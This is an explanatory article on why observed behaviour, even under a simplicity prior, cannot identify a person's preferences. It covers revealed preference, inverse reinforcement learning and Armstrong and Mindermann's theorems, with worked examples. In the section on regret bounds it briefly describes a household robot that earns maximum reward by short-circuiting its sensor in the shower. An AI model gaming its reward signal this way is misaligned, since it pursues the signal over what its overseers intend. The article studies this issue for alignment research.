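# Partial preferences, and why behaviour does not reveal what people want even under a simplicity prior

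## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists from the choices of people and animals in experiments, and computer scientists from recordings of someone driving a car or doing some other task, often to build a machine that will pursue the same goals. Because they can observe only actions, they all need some assumption about how well people pursue their goals before an action counts as evidence for one goal over another. Between 2017 and 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined where that assumption could come from. With Sören Mindermann he argued that neither behaviour, however much of it is observed, nor a general preference for simple explanations can supply it. He then proposed to define preferences by what happens in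 the mental models people use to picture and compare situations.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Suppose Anna dislikes office work but accepts a job in an insurer's claims department. Her brother thinks she wants the salary and has correctly judged that it makes up for the tedium. A friend thinks she wants interesting work above all and took the job out of an exaggerated fear of unemployment. Both accounts explain her decision. Each combines a goal with an assumption about how well Anna pursues it, so anyone who changes the goal can still explain her behaviour by changing the assumption about her competence.

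Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, gave these two halves a mathematical form. They start with a person's *policy*, a complete account of what that person would do in every situation. Anna's acceptance is one entry in her policy. Other entries cover what she would have done at two thirds of the salary, or what she would do if a theatre offered her work next spring. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. No real observer knows nearly that much, but the assumption ensures that any remaining uncertainty is not due to having watched too little.

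A *reward function* $R$ gives each action in each situation a number, here between −1 and 1, for how much the person wants it. On the brother's account, accepting the job might score 0.6 and declining it 0.1. On the friend's account, accepting scores −0.4 and declining 0.3. A *planner* $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The brother's planner picks the action with the highest reward. The friend's planner first subtracts 1 from the reward of any action that leaves Anna unemployed, then picks the action with the highest result. Declining then scores −0.7, below the −0.4 for accepting, so Anna signs.

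A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ form a *compatible pair*, or a decomposition of the observed policy $\dot\pi$, when together they produce it exactly, so that $p(R) = \dot\pi$. The brother's and the friend's candidate pairs both fit the one decision described here, but to be compatible they would also have to fit every other entry in Anna's policy.

*Regret* is how much reward a person loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. If $V_R^\pi$ is the average total reward from policy $\pi$, and $V_R^*$ is the highest average any policy could achieve, the regret is $V_R^* - V_R^\pi$. Under the brother's reward function, Anna chose the better option, so her regret for the single decision about the job is zero. Under the friend's, it is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. A recruiter who wants to help Anna and shares the brother's view will find her another claims job when this one ends,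 and if the friend is right, each such job adds another 0.7 to her regret.

Reward functions score one action at a time, but some things people care about depend on more than a single moment. Anna may want to keep a promise to her late mother, and whether an action keeps that promise depends on what happened years before. A *utility function* scores whole worlds, including their history, by how good they are according to a person's preferences. The impossibility results concern reward functions, while the theory Armstrong developed afterwards is meant to produce a utility function.

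### Revealed preference

The oldest formal method for inferring wants from choices comes from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes at American University). If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was on offer at no higher cost, she reveals that she prefers the first. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how this principle became a test. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a shopper who reveals a preference for basket A over basket B never reveals a preference for B over A on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement to chains of baskets, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not reveal a preference for C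 over A.

A small example shows the weak axiom failing. In the first week tea costs €1 and coffee €2, and a shopper spends €10 on two packets of tea and four of coffee. In the second week the prices swap, and she spends €10 on four packets of tea and two of coffee. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for €8, so her purchases reveal that she prefers each basket to the other.

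Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of such purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test exactly when the shopper could have been maximising some utility function (economists here mean a function that scores baskets of goods, which is narrower than one that scores whole worlds). The theorem assumes that for every basket there is another one close by that the shopper likes better. Without this assumption, every list of purchases would be consistent with maximising a utility function, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy anything.

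Revealed preference theory therefore assumes that people choose what they want most among the things they can afford. Checking whether a shopper's purchases are consistent is a partial test of this assumption. But if her purchases in two weeks are inconsistent, the theory cannot establish which week was the mistake, and even a consistent shopper may be consistently buying what she does not want. Armstrong and Mindermann regard revealed preference as an acceptable approximation in many cases but object to taking it too far, because a person who misses a goal that was within reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

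### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function and a machine learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addresses the reverse problem of finding the reward function from a policy and a description of the environment. The reward function is useful even when the policy is known, because a machine that only copies a person can never do better than that person. A goal is also usually much shorter to describe than all the behaviour that serves it, and it carries over to places where the old behaviour would be useless. For example, a driver who wants to arrive quickly and unhurt still wants this on a new road, where habits learned on the old one are little help.

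The environment in this work is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and for each action the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Ng and Russell assume that the policy is optimal, and let the reward depend only on the state reached. A reward function $R$ is then consistent with the policy $\pi$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

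$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the transition probabilities under the policy and under the action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the expected total reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the agent would gain nothing by taking action $a$ once and then returning to its policy.

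Many reward functions usually satisfy these inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere always does. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, which is to pick the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers mostly stopped assuming that people choose perfectly and assumed instead that they make random errors, with errors that lose more reward being less frequent. Neither assumption allows for the friend's account of Anna, in which she errs in the same direction every time.

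### Rescaled rewards and unseen environments

Part of this ambiguity is harmless, and more observation can remove another part. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished the two and called the harmless part representational unidentifiability. It arises because different numbers can express the same incentives. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal choices the same in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

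Amin and Singh put the constant reward, under which all actions are equally good, in the same category. No experiment can rule it out, so they exclude it from their definition of success. An algorithm succeeds if it finds the right reward function, up to rescaling, for every agent whose reward is not constant, whatever it outputs for the other agents. This is sensible when the agent is known to choose optimally and to care about something. The constant reward is a much bigger problem when the observer must also infer the planner.

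Experimental unidentifiability, the other kind, comes from observing the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x has a reward, or that another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in this maze. An experimenter can tell them apart by moving the walls, and can also compare the two rewards, for instance by finding that the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

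An experimenter with full control over the environment needs very few rounds of experiments to infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers choices between many pairs of states at once and keeps the winners, which halves the number of candidates for the best state in every round. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty about all the rewards at once. For 1,024 states, this takes ten rounds to find the best, ten to find the worst and another ten to determine every reward to within a thousandth of the range. Amin and Singh concede that nobody could control a real agent's environment so freely, and they offer an algorithm that picks the most informative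 environments when only a limited set is available.

All of this depends on the agent choosing optimally. If Anna accepts gambles because she misjudges odds, the procedure converges on the wrong numbers just as quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore added a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent's rationality is unknown, because for any reward function some planner produces the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments may not remove it.

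### Why simplicity usually helps

In every science, not just the study of preferences, infinitely many hypotheses fit the data, and the usual remedy is to favour simple ones. To define simplicity precisely, theorists use *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates an object. This length depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, because a program that translates between them has a fixed size. A *simplicity prior* gives hypotheses with shorter programs a higher initial probability. In the standard version, a hypothesis of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

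Take five measurements: at $x$ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 a quantity $y$ has the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The line $y = 2x + 1$ fits them exactly. So does

$$y = 2x + 1 + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

for any number $c$ at all, since the added term is zero at all five points. At $x = 5$ the line gives 11 and the other curve gives $11 + 120c$, which can be any number one likes. Judged by fit alone, the five measurements carry no information about the sixth.

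The simplicity prior breaks the tie in favour of the line. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for the line takes 20 bits and the program for the curve with $c = 1$ takes 45. The line then starts with $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times the curve's weight, and the measurements do not change that ratio because both fit perfectly. A curve through some particular strange value at $x = 5$ needs a particular $c$, and specifying it in the program takes still more bits. If the curve with $c = 1$ is correct, the prior will lead to one wrong prediction before the sixth measurement comes out at 131 and eliminates the line.

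No Free Lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other when every possibility counts equally. They generally no longer apply once simpler possibilities count for more. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether favouring simplicity also works for compatible pairs, where each hypothesis is a planner together with a reward function. They concluded that it does not, because some of the shortest programs describe pairs that nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants.

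### From the impossibility result to partial preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann circulated the argument as a preprint around the end of 2017. Armstrong was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Mindermann had been an intern. When FHI announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the paper, it described the problem as learning a person's values and biases at the same time, where earlier methods had tried to learn only the values. The conference version had a new title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Its abstract ends with a call for simple "normative" assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as a preference or as rational, and observing behaviour cannot establish them.

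Armstrong's own candidate for such an assumption was that preferences reside in people's mental models. His post *Partial preferences and models* set out the basic unit, the partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect. By the end of March 2019 he had followed it with posts on exchange rates between preferences and on preferences about distant situations. Later that year he published a long programme, *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he divided the work into two parts: identifying people's internal models, which yield the partial preferences, and combining these into one overall preference for each person. He said listeners tended to have strong opinions about the second part, but he thought the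 first more important because it determines which partial preferences there are to combine.

Armstrong then wrote a series of toy models, in which he meant to take a simple algorithm, standing in for a human, through every step of the agenda. The first, *Toy model piece #1: Partial preferences revisited*, appeared on 29 July 2019 and replaced his earlier formal definition of a partial preference. By 12 September he was revising the definition again in the fourth piece. The first piece now carries a note that its model is obsolete.

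Armstrong's later work grew out of a difficulty he had already singled out in the podcast. He said there that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to deal with, because people have no preferences yet about situations they have never considered. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, he was working on how a goal should change when the model of the world used to define it changes. He argued in the interview that an AI system gains a better model of the world as it becomes more capable, and that things will go badly wrong if its goals stay as they were in the old model.

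## Any preference can be made to fit any behaviour

Suppose Ruth always orders tea when a café offers her tea or coffee. She may love tea and pick the drink she likes. She may also love coffee and reliably pick the drink she likes least, or she may not care what she drinks and order tea out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, or any others that fit her choices. They also proved that anyone who acts on her behalf without further assumptions risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

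### Three accounts of one order

The café is a small example of the worlds Armstrong and Mindermann consider, which are Markov decision processes without a reward function, as in Ng and Russell's work. The person always takes the same action in a given state. This excludes anyone who learns or gets bored, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results also apply to policies that depend on the past.

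Ruth makes her decision in a single state with two actions, so the only possible policies are ordering tea and ordering coffee. A reward function is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each drink. A planner maps every pair to a drink, so it also determines what Ruth would order if her preferences were different.

| Ruth | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
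| Tea-lover | 1 | −1 | picks the highest reward | tea |
| Coffee-lover | −1 | 1 | picks the lowest reward | tea |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards | tea |

The three planners would produce different orders if Ruth's wants were different. If tea were worth −1 to her and coffee 1, the tea-lover's planner would switch her to coffee and the other two would keep her on tea. But her policy contains only the orders she places with the wants she has, and all three planners produce those same orders.

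### Theorem 1

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, including $R$. The creature of habit's planner is of this kind. It produces the same behaviour whether Ruth values tea at 0.3 and coffee at 0.9 or wants nothing.

Counting the possible pairs shows that the result does not depend on that one peculiar planner. If rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are nine reward functions and $2^9 = 512$ planners, making 4,608 pairs. For any given reward function, half of the planners, 256, output tea. An observer who considers all pairs equally likely can discard half of them after learning that Ruth orders tea, but 256 pairs remain for each reward function, so the probability of each reward function is still one ninth.

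The observer does learn a little about the planner, because it can't be one that always outputs coffee. Any planner that outputs tea for at least one reward function is still possible.

### Why so short a proof matters

With a proof this short, one might suspect that the theorem is empty. Its use is to show where the information about Ruth's wants must come from. If her planner is independent of her rewards, the probability of a reward function given her policy $\dot\pi$ is

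$$P(R \mid \dot\pi) \;\propto\; P(R) \sum_{p:\; p(R) = \dot\pi} P(p).$$

The sum is the total probability of the planners that turn $R$ into what Ruth does. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and she picks either what she likes best or what she likes least. If she orders tea, an observer who thinks 99% of people pick what they like best will conclude that the odds are 99 to 1 that she prefers tea. An observer who thinks the two planners are equally common will learn nothing about which she prefers. Both saw the same orders, so their conclusions differ only because they made different assumptions about planners.

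Economists have a similar theorem, which Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) call "mathematically trivial" in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. They show that even unlimited data on the choices of a person who never makes mistakes would not reveal which situations make her better off, because her well-being may depend on what other options she had. Suppose Ruth's sister runs the café and blends the tea herself. Ruth prefers coffee, but ordering it in front of her sister would make her feel so guilty that she is better off ordering tea. She would be happiest if the tea ran out, because she could then order coffee without guilt. Letting her choose between this café and one that serves only coffee would not reveal this if she would feel just as guilty about going to the other café.

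Economists normally assume that the menu does not affect how much a person enjoys what she picks. This assumption is often reasonable, and Kőszegi and Rabin see little reason to worry about most of the conclusions economists have drawn using it, as they explain in the fuller version of their argument, *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008). But they want economists to state the assumption openly, so that economists can examine it where it looks doubtful and look for other evidence, such as measurements of happiness.

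A reader of Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* similarly objected that natural assumptions are plentiful. He had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, and he thought this was enough to reject the idea that he always does what he least wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but replied that very many others remain and that nobody had spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail. Making the sandwich is evidence against the reader's example only if we already believe that he did not want to stab himself.

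### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a machine has watched Ruth and must now serve her tea or coffee. If tea is worth 1 to her and coffee −1, serving coffee has a regret of 2, and if the values are swapped, serving tea does. Either choice risks a regret of 2, the maximum for a single drink when rewards lie between −1 and 1. A machine that chooses by flipping a fair coin gives Ruth an average reward of 0 in both cases. The best possible reward is 1, so the machine's expected regret is only 1.

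No machine can do better than the coin. A machine that serves tea with probability $q$ has a regret of $2(1-q)$ if Ruth is the tea-lover and $2q$ if she is the coffee-lover. These add up to 2 for any $q$, so the larger is at least 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann's second theorem extends this to any world with the same states and actions as the one in which the machine observed the person, even if actions have different effects there. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)$ be the largest regret of the machine's policy $\pi$ under any reward function. Then

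$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi').$$

The proof compares a reward function $R$ with its reverse, $-R$. Reversing the rewards reverses the value of every policy, so $V_{-R}^{\pi} = -V_R^{\pi}$. The two regrets of $\pi$ then add up to

$$(V_R^* - V_R^\pi) + (V_{-R}^* + V_R^\pi) = V_R^* + V_{-R}^*,$$

and $\pi$ has dropped out. Since $-V_{-R}^*$ is the lowest value any policy can have under $R$, the right-hand side is the gap between the best and the worst policy for $R$. At least one of the two regrets must be half of that gap or more. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap gives the theorem. By Theorem 1, both this $R$ and its reverse are compatible with whatever the person did, so having observed her does not improve the guarantee.

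The bound goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. One of its examples is a household robot that gets the maximum signal when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell whether the signal is false in the shower or false when it bakes cakes. If any kind of corruption is possible, every true reward function with values between 0 and 1 has a reversed version that, with a matching corruption, produces exactly the same signals. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so whatever the robot gains under one it loses under the other.

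In Ruth's case the planner corresponds to the corruption, since it comes between her rewards and what the machine observes. An anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference paper made this comparison, saw little new in the bound, and advised them to give more space to their argument about simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies without randomness, which rules out the coin, while Everitt and colleagues allow random policies. The proof works either way because it uses only average rewards. A machine that serves Ruth every day could also alternate between the drinks instead of using a coin. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, only one of which carries a reward. If the machine does not know which, no strategy has a better worst case than alternating, which loses half of the attainable value.

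By this measure, serving Ruth the tea she always orders is worse than flipping a coin. The measure depends only on the worst case, so a coffee-lover who always orders the wrong drink counts as much as a tea-lover who orders the right one, however rare such coffee-lovers are. The bound shows that a machine needs some belief about planners to justify choosing tea over the coin, but it does not estimate how likely the tea is to disappoint Ruth.

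### Watching Ruth in more situations

Amin and Singh resolved one kind of ambiguity by observing an agent in new environments. The café's owner could try this by changing the prices. Suppose Ruth takes tea when both drinks are free, but coffee when tea costs €3 and coffee stays free. A tea-lover would do this if tea were worth 0.8 to her, coffee were worth 0.4, and each euro spent took away 0.2. At €3, tea is worth only 0.2 to her after the price is counted, so she picks coffee.

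Ruth's choices also fit if the sign of every number is reversed and she picks the lowest reward. Tea is then worth −0.8, coffee −0.4, and each euro spent adds 0.2. When both drinks are free, she takes tea at −0.8. When tea costs €3, its reward rises to −0.2, so she takes coffee at −0.4. The creature of habit fits as well, with a planner that outputs tea when both are free and coffee when tea costs €3. The owner has learned something useful about what Ruth will order at different prices, but still does not know which drink she likes.

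The same reversal works for any number of situations. For a planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the rewards it receives and then does what $p$ would do with them, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as the original. This is the third source of ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann added to Amin and Singh's two. Unlike rescaling the rewards, reversing them matters, because it turns the best drink for Ruth into the worst.

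Asking Ruth which drink she likes does not solve the problem either, because her answer is another action in another situation. Her full policy already includes that answer, along with her order at every price and on every menu, so an observer who knows the full policy would learn nothing new from an experiment. A real observer knows only part of the policy and can learn more by watching, since every new order rules out some of the policies Ruth might be following. But each remaining policy is still compatible with every reward function.

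The ambiguity remains even if we rule out explanations in which someone seeks out what she hates. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a second button until the next flip, and so on. Suppose a hypnotist similarly switches Ruth from tea to coffee in one session and back in the next. Perhaps she wants tea and the hypnotist overrides her wishes, or she wants coffee and the hypnotist frees her from an inhibition, or each session changes which drink she likes. All three explanations are ordinary, but they differ greatly in how much blame the hypnotist deserves. One commenter suggested that biology could settle the matter for Armstrong's agent, because a switch that lowers its evolutionary fitness has damaged it. This answer relies on a standard of damage that does not come from the agent's behaviour.

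### The comparison with Hume

David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this problem. The person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought", and inferring the reward function from the behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward function influences the behaviour.

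A list of Ruth's orders does not state what she wants, so inferring what she wants requires another premise, such as that she orders what she likes best. A longer list would not supply that premise, just as more facts about how people behave would not establish how they should behave.

But a claim about what Ruth wants describes Ruth. It can be true that she wants tea even if tea keeps her awake and she ought to order water. Wants also normally cause behaviour, while a duty Ruth has never heard of has no effect on what she orders. In this respect, working out her wants is more like diagnosing an illness than working out her duties. A doctor cannot tell from a fever alone which infection caused it, but that is not an ethical problem, and a blood test may settle it.

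Theorem 1 concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out some counterpart to the blood test. But behaviourists, in the loose sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism, hold that nobody can know of a difference between two states of mind unless the associated behaviour also differs. On that view, nobody could ever know which of the three accounts of Ruth is right.

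An observer who calls one of Ruth's orders a mistake is making a value judgement, because that requires a standard for choosing well. Deciding what counts as a want also requires a value judgement. Ruth might enjoy coffee more and still, on reflection, be glad to be a tea-drinker. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people value things in many different ways. Which of these a machine should learn is a further question.

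Hume's gap, in its original sense, lies between knowing what people want and deciding what to do about it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* treats the question of which values people ought to build into machines as normative. Many researchers answer it by defining human values as preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this approach dominates both the theory and the practice of the field. Under that definition, finding out that Ruth wants tea is enough to give a machine its goal, but no fact about Ruth establishes that the definition is right.

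## Why favouring simple explanations does not settle it

Ruth's orders fit every reward function, given a suitable planner, so anyone who serves her needs a reason to believe in one planner more than another. Armstrong at first thought description length might provide that reason. He and Mindermann then proved that, in any reasonable programming language, some pairs of planner and reward function that fit a policy trivially are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair. They also argued, but did not prove, that the pairs people would accept as an account of a person are longer.

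Another of Ruth's habits helps to tell these pairs apart. Every morning she buys a day ticket for the train, although a monthly pass would cost less. People who know her think she likes tea and wants to save money, but never plans beyond the same evening. A pair is *sensible* if it agrees with such human judgements about what Ruth wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs "reasonable" and give no stricter definition, because a formal one would probably already solve the whole problem.

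### Three degenerate pairs

The *indifferent pair* describes Ruth as a creature of habit, as in the café example, but across her whole life. Its planner $p_{\dot\pi}$ outputs her policy $\dot\pi$ whatever reward function it is given, and the reward function in the pair is zero everywhere.

The *greedy pair* puts all the information about Ruth into the reward function. The greedy planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation and never looks ahead:

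$$p_g(R)(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a R(s,a).$$

The reward function $R_{\dot\pi}$ gives 1 to whatever Ruth does in a situation and 0 to everything else she could have done. She therefore always takes the action with the highest reward, so $p_g(R_{\dot\pi}) = \dot\pi$.

The *anti-greedy pair* reverses both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. The planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest reward, and $-R_{\dot\pi}$ gives −1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, so the planner again picks the action she takes.

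| Pair | Tea | Coffee | Day ticket | Monthly pass | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | what Ruth does |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | the lowest reward |

All three pairs fit any policy by definition. Each pair predicts Ruth's behaviour perfectly because it contains a complete description of that behaviour. But a machine acting in her place would do very different things depending on which reward it used. With a reward of zero, any ticket is as good as any other. With $R_{\dot\pi}$, the machine would go on buying day tickets for ever. With $-R_{\dot\pi}$, it would avoid everything Ruth does, so it would order coffee and buy the monthly pass, and it would be right about the pass only by accident.

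None of these pairs can represent someone who is good at choosing drinks and bad at choosing tickets. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, Ruth's regret is zero, so she never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair she loses 1 at every step, and everything she does is a mistake of exactly the same size. (Armstrong and Mindermann give this figure as −1, but by their own definition of regret it is +1.)

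Armstrong describes the complexity as shifting between the planner and the reward function in a pair. In the indifferent pair it is all in the planner, so penalising long reward functions alone would still allow that pair. Penalising only long planners would likewise allow the greedy pair, because its complexity is all in the reward function.

### Building the pairs with short programs

To compare lengths, Armstrong and Mindermann break the construction of these pairs into six basic operations.

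| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | a planner $p$ | the pair $(p, 0)$ |
| $f_2$ | a reward function $R$ | the pair $(p_g, R)$ |
| $f_3$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ |
| $f_5$ | a policy $\pi$ | the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ |
| $f_6$ | a policy $\pi$ | the reward function $R_\pi$ |

Each of them takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. For $f_6$, the program runs the policy on a situation and returns 1 if the result matches the action in question and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner in $f_2$ needs a loop that goes through the actions and stores the best one so far.

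Chaining the operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one:

$$F_1 = f_1 \circ f_5 \circ f_3, \qquad F_2 = f_2 \circ f_6 \circ f_3, \qquad F_3 = f_4 \circ F_2, \qquad F_4 = f_4.$$

Read from right to left, $F_1$ runs the pair to get the policy, builds the indifferent planner from that policy, and adds a zero reward. $F_2$ produces the greedy pair in the same way, and $F_3$ reverses the result to give the anti-greedy pair. $F_4$ only reverses the pair it receives.

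Let $K(p,R)$ be the description length of a pair in some programming language. The language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four constructions ever adds more than $c$ bits, so that for every pair and every $i$ from 1 to 4

$$K(F_i(p,R)) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

Some value of $c$ always exists in the languages that theorists use to define description length. As *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) explains, applying a computable function to an object adds at most a fixed number of bits to the object's description length, which depends on the function but not on the object. This bound holds because a program for the result can consist of the program for the object followed by the program for the function.

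The size of $c$ matters, and it depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormously long program. A simplicity prior would then pick the sensible pair, but only because the designer already knew it and built it in. The definition excludes such a language unless $c$ is enormous, because turning the sensible pair into a degenerate one would add a huge number of bits.

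There is no agreed criterion for which languages are reasonable, so Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how low $c$ should be. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes a 1965 remark by Andrei Kolmogorov, who expected the lengths measured in different reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is accurate enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but if two pairs differ by only a few hundred bits, a change of language might reverse which is shorter.

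### Proposition 7: degenerate pairs are almost as short as any

In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with the person's policy.

To prove this, let $(p^*, R^*)$ be the shortest compatible pair, whatever it looks like. Because it is compatible, running it gives the policy: $f_3(p^*, R^*) = p^*(R^*) = \dot\pi$. The remaining steps of $F_1$ turn $\dot\pi$ into the indifferent pair, so

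$$K(p_{\dot\pi}, 0) = K(F_1(p^*, R^*)) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c.$$

The indifferent pair is compatible, so it can't be shorter than $(p^*, R^*)$, and its length is within $c$ bits of the minimum. Using $F_2$ and $F_3$ in place of $F_1$ gives the same result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The proof works because degenerate pairs are barely longer than the policy they produce, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, since it must contain enough information to generate that policy.

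Proposition 7 does not show that a degenerate pair is shorter than the sensible one. Suppose the shortest way to generate everything Ruth does is to start from her love of tea, her wish to save money and her habit of not planning beyond the evening, and calculate what follows. The shortest program for the indifferent pair would then run the sensible pair, keep the resulting policy and attach a reward of zero, using up to $c$ extra bits. The sensible pair would be the shortest of all, and the proposition would still hold.

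### Proposition 8: reversing every want costs little

In a c-reasonable language, any pair $(p, R)$ and its reverse $(-p, -R)$ differ in length by at most $c$ bits.

Both pairs produce the same policy, because the two minus signs cancel. Since $F_4$ turns $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$, the reversed pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the original. Applying $F_4$ to the reversed pair brings back the original, so the original is at most $c$ bits longer than the reversed one. Together these give

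$$|K(-p,-R) - K(p,R)| \le c.$$

The result also applies to the sensible pair. In its reversed version, Ruth hates tea and hates saving money. She always aims for whatever she hates most, so she orders tea. The monthly pass would save her the most money, which would suit her aim best, but she misses it because she does not think beyond the evening. This account is as detailed as the sensible one and includes the same short-sightedness, but a machine that acted on it would try to make every part of her life worse.

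The two programs may even be the same length. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in the planner and switching the sign of each number in the reward function can often turn a program for the sensible pair into one for the reversed pair without making it longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions for any c-reasonable language, but that familiar programming languages have a small $c$ is a judgement based on how easy the six operations are to write. They extend the argument to complexity measures that also count a program's running time. In a note on Armstrong's post, however, the editor cautions that the argument does not clearly carry over to the penalties machine learning researchers use to keep their models simple.

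### An illustration in bits

To see how a simplicity prior treats pairs like these, suppose that the shortest program for Ruth's policy takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that building a degenerate pair from it adds at most 30 bits, as does reversing a pair, and that the shortest sensible pair takes 1,200 bits, of which 1,000 determine what she does and 200 record her biases. Those 200 bits are only enough for twenty numbers with a precision of about one part in a thousand, since each number takes ten bits.

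The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". The hypotheses must be written as programs in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1.

| Pair | Length in bits | Weight compared with the sensible pair |
|---|---|---|
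| Each degenerate pair | at most 1,030 | at least $2^{170}$, about $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Sensible pair | 1,200 | 1 |
| Reversed sensible pair | 1,170 to 1,230 | between $2^{-30}$ and $2^{30}$ |

The prior therefore favours each degenerate pair over the sensible one by odds of at least $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ to 1. A real person's policy would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, but this doesn't affect the odds, because every compatible pair has to include the policy and so its length cancels.

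Which pair the prior favours depends on how the 200 bits for the biases compare with the 30 for the operations. If Ruth's biases took only 20 bits to record, the sensible pair would take 1,020 bits and a degenerate pair 1,030, so the prior would favour the sensible pair by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. The two propositions allow either outcome, so the case against simplicity depends on whether sensible pairs need many more bits than the policy does.

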